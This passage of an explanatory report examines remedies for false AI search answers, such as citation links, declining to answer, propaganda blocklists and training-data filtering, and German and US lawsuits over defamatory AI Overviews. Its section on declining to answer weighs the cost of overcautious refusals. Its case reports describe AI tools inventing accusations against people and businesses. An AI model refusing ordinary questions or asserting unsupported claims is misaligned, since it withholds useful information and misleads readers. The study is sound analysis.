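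Search companies can also make answers easier to check. Aral and colleagues propose linking every substantial claim to the exact passage that supports it. A reader could then see in seconds that a page doesn't contain the claim, or that the AI has misread the page. The links would also give the company a reason to find a supporting passage before showing a claim, because readers would easily notice if one were missing.

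However, a passage can mislead when read alone. The Wikipedia page behind Google's answer about Bob Marley's museum gave both 1986 and 1987 as the opening year. A link to the sentence with 1987 would have supported the wrong answer and might have kept readers from seeing the correct year, 1986. Passage links also can't help when the page is wrong.

A typical overview makes about a dozen claims in a few sentences, so linking each one to a source could make the overview harder to read. And because links reassure even people who never open them, adding links without checking them could increase over-reliance.

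### Declining to answer

A search engine can avoid giving a wrong AI answer by showing only ordinary results. Google seems to have done this for Covid in 2024, when 1% of Covid queries returned an AI overview, but the share rose to 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers about Covid showed references only 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects, so people were less able to check answers on a topic where mistakes could be dangerous.

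This change may have left people better or worse informed, but the study can't show which, because it measured how often AI answered Covid queries and didn't check the answers' accuracy. If the answers were mostly accurate, the earlier policy had withheld useful information.

A search tool that declines to answer makes fewer errors but also gives fewer right answers. If 9% of its answers are wrong, refusing 100 questions prevents nine wrong answers and withholds 91 right ones. For someone who would otherwise get no answer, refusing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. That could be true of a question about the dose of a child's medicine, but not of one about a film's release date.

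People usually lose less when a search engine withholds an AI answer than when a chatbot declines to respond, because the search engine still gives them a page of links. But those links can mislead people too, especially in a data void. Leading chatbots now decline less often, and by August 2025 they no longer declined any of NewsGuard's test questions about the news.

A tool can also answer in part, as Claude did when it reported Russia's claim to have captured Volnoye but noted the lack of independent confirmation. An answer like this gives people the available information and a reason to doubt it, but they will miss that reason if they stop reading before the caveat.

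### Blocking propaganda sites

Companies could stop their AI tools from using known propaganda sites. Sanctions alone have not been enough. Nilsson-Julien reported that chatbots were still citing the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice in July 2026.

In GDI's small test, a blocklist cut the number of answers for which Claude's search results included at least one such site from 30 of 34 to one. Claude still agreed with the disputed claims about as often, in 10 of the 34 answers in one version of the test and 13 in the other.

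If the list really made no difference, a likely reason is that blocking the original site can leave copies of its content on other websites. This could even make an answer more misleading, because readers are less likely to recognise the copies as state media.

Blocking these sources also prevents legitimate uses of them. Someone who asks how Russia justifies an attack needs to know what its government said. GDI accepts that an answer can cite a hostile state's site if it names the source clearly and puts the claim in context.

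Whoever writes the list gains power over what people can find. A mistake could remove an honest website from the answers millions of people see, and its owner and readers might never know. Even well-documented lists attract political opposition. The US government used an immigration policy to bar Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), from the country. GDI reports that a federal court has since put the policy on hold. Companies could reduce the risk of abuse by publishing their lists and letting sites appeal, but propagandists would then know when to move to a new address.

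### Filtering training data

Blocking a site from search doesn't change what a model has already learned from it. To keep a model from learning propaganda, developers can remove it from the training data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a model covering 34 European languages. They first removed websites on lists of propaganda sources, including the kind that Latvia's media regulator has blocked.

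They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained. They then deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the documents.

Deleting whole topics removes reliable writing along with propaganda. The discarded groups could have included independent Russian journalists' reports on the war, ordinary history articles and health advice for gay readers. A model trained without them may be less accurate on these subjects in Russian, and may be worse at recognising propaganda when a search retrieves it. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, but those tests don't measure whether the filtering made it more resistant to false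 claims.

More targeted filters would lose less, but they need someone to identify the false claims. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) promotes guardrails that it describes as "completely" cleansing models of planted falsehoods. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such filters, so the claim needs independent testing. A list of false claims can't include newly invented stories, which a model with web access could retrieve even if its training data were clean.

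### Publishing reliable pages where none exist

If AI tools repeat propaganda mainly because they find nothing else, publishing better pages should help. Alyukov and colleagues' findings support this approach, since the chatbots they tested cited Pravda sites on obscure subjects and never on well-known ones. Unlike a blocklist, publishing new pages doesn't remove anyone's access to a source, and it also helps people who use ordinary search.

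Debunking false stories mainly requires labour. A propagandist can invent a battle in a minute, while a reporter may need days to establish that it never happened. Reliable publishers can't match a network that produces thousands of articles a day, but they don't need to, because few people will ever ask about most of those stories.

Choosing which false stories to answer is harder. A fact-check of an obscure rumour may introduce it to new readers, and AI tools can misread the fact-check, as may have happened with Thomas Germain's article about his hot dog hoax. Starting the page with the correct fact and repeating the false claim only where necessary might reduce this risk, though nobody has tested this approach on search tools.

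Someone also has to pay for the work. Aral and colleagues propose that AI companies share revenue with the publishers whose pages they use, which could replace some of the income publishers lose when people stop visiting their sites. But payments based on how often an AI cites a page would favour popular subjects over data voids. The companies could help more directly by telling fact-checkers and public agencies which common questions have few good pages answering them, since only the companies can see both how often people ask a question and how few good pages answer it.

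## Who is responsible for a false search answer?

Search companies have less reason to pay for better safeguards if readers bear the consequences of wrong answers. Google warns that AI Overviews make mistakes, which suggests that readers should check for themselves. In 2026 a German court rejected that argument and held Google responsible for false claims about two publishers. Another German court took a different view four days later, and US courts have not settled the question. Most of these cases concern damaged reputations, so they do not cover most false answers.

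### The older rule for search engines

Courts have usually shielded search engines from liability because these point to pages that other people wrote. If a blog falsely accuses a bakery of failing a hygiene inspection, the blogger made the accusation and the search engine only helped people find it. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a note by the law firm SKW Schwarz, a search engine usually becomes liable for someone else's page only if it knows the page is unlawful and fails to remove or block it. Lawyers call this rule "notice and takedown".

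Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, explained this rule in 2018. It said that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance could put search engines out of business. A search engine also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it can't easily check whether what they wrote is true.

These reasons apply less well to an AI Overview. Suppose the blog was about a different bakery with a similar name, and the overview confused the two. The blogger has written nothing false, so if Google isn't responsible either, the bakery has nobody to sue.

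### The Munich ruling

LG München I (2026) was a similar case, involving a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. A regional court in Munich issued the judgment on 28 May, and the press reported it in June. In January, when someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. It cited a law firm's warning that was about another company and did not mention the publishers.

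The publishers complained on 2 February by lawyer's letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in its own words, organized the material under its own headings and gave readers advice. Above all, it connected the publishers with certain companies, which none of the linked pages did. The court reasoned that Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

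The court also found that the reasons for shielding ordinary search did not apply to AI Overviews. People can find their way around the internet using the links alone, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

| What Google shows | Who makes the statement | When Google must act under German case law |
|---|---|---|
| Links to other websites | The other websites | After notice of an obvious violation |
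| Autocomplete suggestions | Google | After learning of a possible violation |
| AI Overviews, according to the Munich court | Google | At the latest after a complaint, even if the violation is not obvious |

The last row leaves open whether Google must check every overview before showing it. The court said it might be reasonable to require a check only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained.

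Checking after a complaint seems feasible, since Xu and colleagues have already used a language model to compare thousands of overviews with the pages they cite. Checking every overview before it appears would be much harder, because Google would have to do it within seconds for an enormous number of searches. It also wouldn't catch a false claim that the overview had copied accurately from a bad page.

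Google argued that the accusations had some basis because customers had complained online about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. The court replied that reviews by unknown users did not prove these claims, and that none described people being tricked into subscribing. Google added that the overview had since changed and now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google rarely produces the same overview twice, and the court considered the change insufficient because the old claims could return.

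The publishers won an injunction but no compensation. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One was to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collector, which the court found was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove.

In a statement to Xpert.Digital for *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said it planned to appeal the ruling and that the case involved "specific and narrowly defined errors", not the way overviews work in general.

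### Does a warning make the reader responsible?

Google told the Munich court that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview through its links. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this did not excuse the false statement. It compared an overview to a newspaper headline. Many people read only the headline, so a newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it.

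The court also noted that if everyone had to check every link, overviews would lose much of their value. Google can hardly promote overviews as time-saving and also expect readers to repeat the search. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google still repeated after the ruling that "people can dig deeper and verify".

A clearer warning might have helped Google. The court noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the ruling does not settle what effect a prominent notice would have. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a US case in which a warning helped OpenAI. The radio host Mark Walters sued the company in 2023 over a false ChatGPT answer. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist who received the answer that it could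 be wrong, and the journalist had not believed the answer.

That reasoning may not protect a company when the reader believes the answer. If an overview falsely accuses a business, the business's customers may see no warning, or may ignore one that appears on every answer. A general notice gives them no reason to doubt one claim more than another, whereas a note that no source connects the two companies would show them which claim to question.

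There is also a practical reason to make the company check. If 100,000 people each spend a minute checking the same false claim, they spend about 1,700 hours in total. The company could check the claim once, or build software to check each new version. It still makes sense for readers to check before a major decision, because they know better than the company how much depends on the answer. But few people open the sources, so a rule that relies on readers will leave most errors in place.

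### A different view in Berlin

On 1 June a regional court in Berlin refused to treat AI answers as the search company's own content (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected when AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheaper imitations of its perfumes, arguing that the search engine was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

The Berlin court held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI answer as a new format for search results. In its view, users do not expect a search company to write its own content, and the many links show them where the information comes from. The court also found that the company did not steer the answer, because the content depended only on what others had published.

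SKW Schwarz suggests that the rulings are compatible. The perfume answers mostly matched the linked pages, while the Munich overview added a false connection. The legal questions also differed. The Berlin court had to decide whether the search company had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. The perfume company did not claim that the search company had ignored a complaint.

But the courts disagreed about how readers would understand an overview. The Munich court thought they would take it as a complete answer, while the Berlin court thought they would see it as a summary of other people's pages. The Munich court also stressed Google's control over the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on the content. The Berlin court's account of the technology is too simple, because a model can add claims that appear on none of the pages it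 retrieved, as happened with the overview in the Munich case.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), another law firm's note, favours the Berlin approach. It warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could encourage companies to remove too much. For example, Google could avoid lawsuits by showing no overviews for searches that combine a company's name with "scam". This would prevent false accusations but also withhold accurate warnings about fraud, leaving people with only the ordinary links.

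Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the Munich view. He cites a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle, a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's invented claim, and a ruling from a higher court in Hamm based on unfair-competition law. He omits the Berlin decision, so "convergence" is too strong. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling could give lower courts clearer guidance.

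### Lawsuits in the United States

US claimants are mostly seeking money, and their cases are moving slowly. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. Former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after finding the claim through Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

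These customers make the case unusually strong because they connect the false answer to lost business. Most people who believe a false accusation choose another company, and the accused company never learns why. So far, the courts have dealt mainly with where to hear the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

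The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a suit over Google's chatbots. He lists 22 false statements they made from August to October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted women and had a criminal record. Google does not argue the statements are true. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. The ruling does not mean Google is liable, because at this stage Delaware courts assume a claimant's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the claim could conceivably succeed.

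As a public figure, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This test is hard to apply to a language model, which has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so the case may depend on what Google's staff knew. Starbuck had complained publicly since December 2023 and sent Google two letters in summer 2025. All 22 statements came after the second letter, which may help him show that Google had been warned, but the judge did not know exactly what the letters said.

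Some of his other evidence is much weaker. Google's own AI is his source for the claims that the false statements reached 2,843,917 people and that Google deliberately biased it against him. Google points out that he is relying on the same technology that he says produces false statements. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge, who had not yet seen any evidence, would not rule out that the AI could examine its own programming. Google's records would be much better evidence on both claims than a chatbot's statements about itself.

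The table also includes an Illinois case described in Mealey's' *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

| Case | What the AI falsely claimed | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | That a radio host had embezzled money | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | That he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled |
| Illinois suit against Google | That a man was serving a life sentence for murder | Google's request to dismiss was pending, November 2025 |
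| Wolf River Electric v. Google | That a state attorney general was suing the company | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault, a criminal record and other accusations | Allowed to proceed, July 2026 |

### Does platform immunity cover AI answers?

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It covers a search engine that links to a defamatory blog, but its protection is doubtful when the search engine's own model writes the defamatory claim.

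The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The argument is strongest when the model invents a claim, because nobody else provided it. A company has a better case for protection if its overview accurately repeats a false statement from a page it cites. The Starbuck ruling does not settle whether Section 230 applies, because Google sought dismissal on other grounds.

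Even where Section 230 applies, it may now save companies less money. In August 2026, a federal appeals court called the law a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, arguing that the law's main benefit was ending baseless cases before legal costs mounted. The case concerned social media, but the same reasoning could affect AI companies that invoke Section 230.

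### Errors that defame nobody

Defamation law doesn't cover most misinformation because a claimant must show that a false statement was about them and harmed their reputation. An overview defames nobody if it gives the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum or wrongly describes a weedkiller as safe for dogs as soon as it dries, though the second mistake could do far more harm. A dog owner would need a different claim, such as negligence, and would have to prove that the answer caused the dog's injury.

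Lawsuits are also rare compared with errors. By a low estimate, Google gives two to three million wrong answers an hour, while PPC Land counted at least six US defamation suits over AI in about two years. Most errors are too trivial to justify a lawsuit, and many people never discover the more serious ones. A ruling against Google could still improve other answers if it led the company to check claims against their sources more generally. But Google could also comply by blocking a few statements about one publisher.

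EU rules for large search engines can cover errors that have no identifiable victim. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, applies its strictest duties to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google and Bing. They must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to public health, elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors review their work, and the European Commission can fine the companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

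In March 2024 the European Commission formally requested information from Google and Microsoft about how they were managing the risks of generative AI in their search engines, including hallucinations. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

These duties concern patterns of harm, so they do not make a company liable for every wrong answer. Regular mistakes about medicines or voting rules could count as a systemic risk even if no single person could sue over them, while a wrong date for a museum probably would not.
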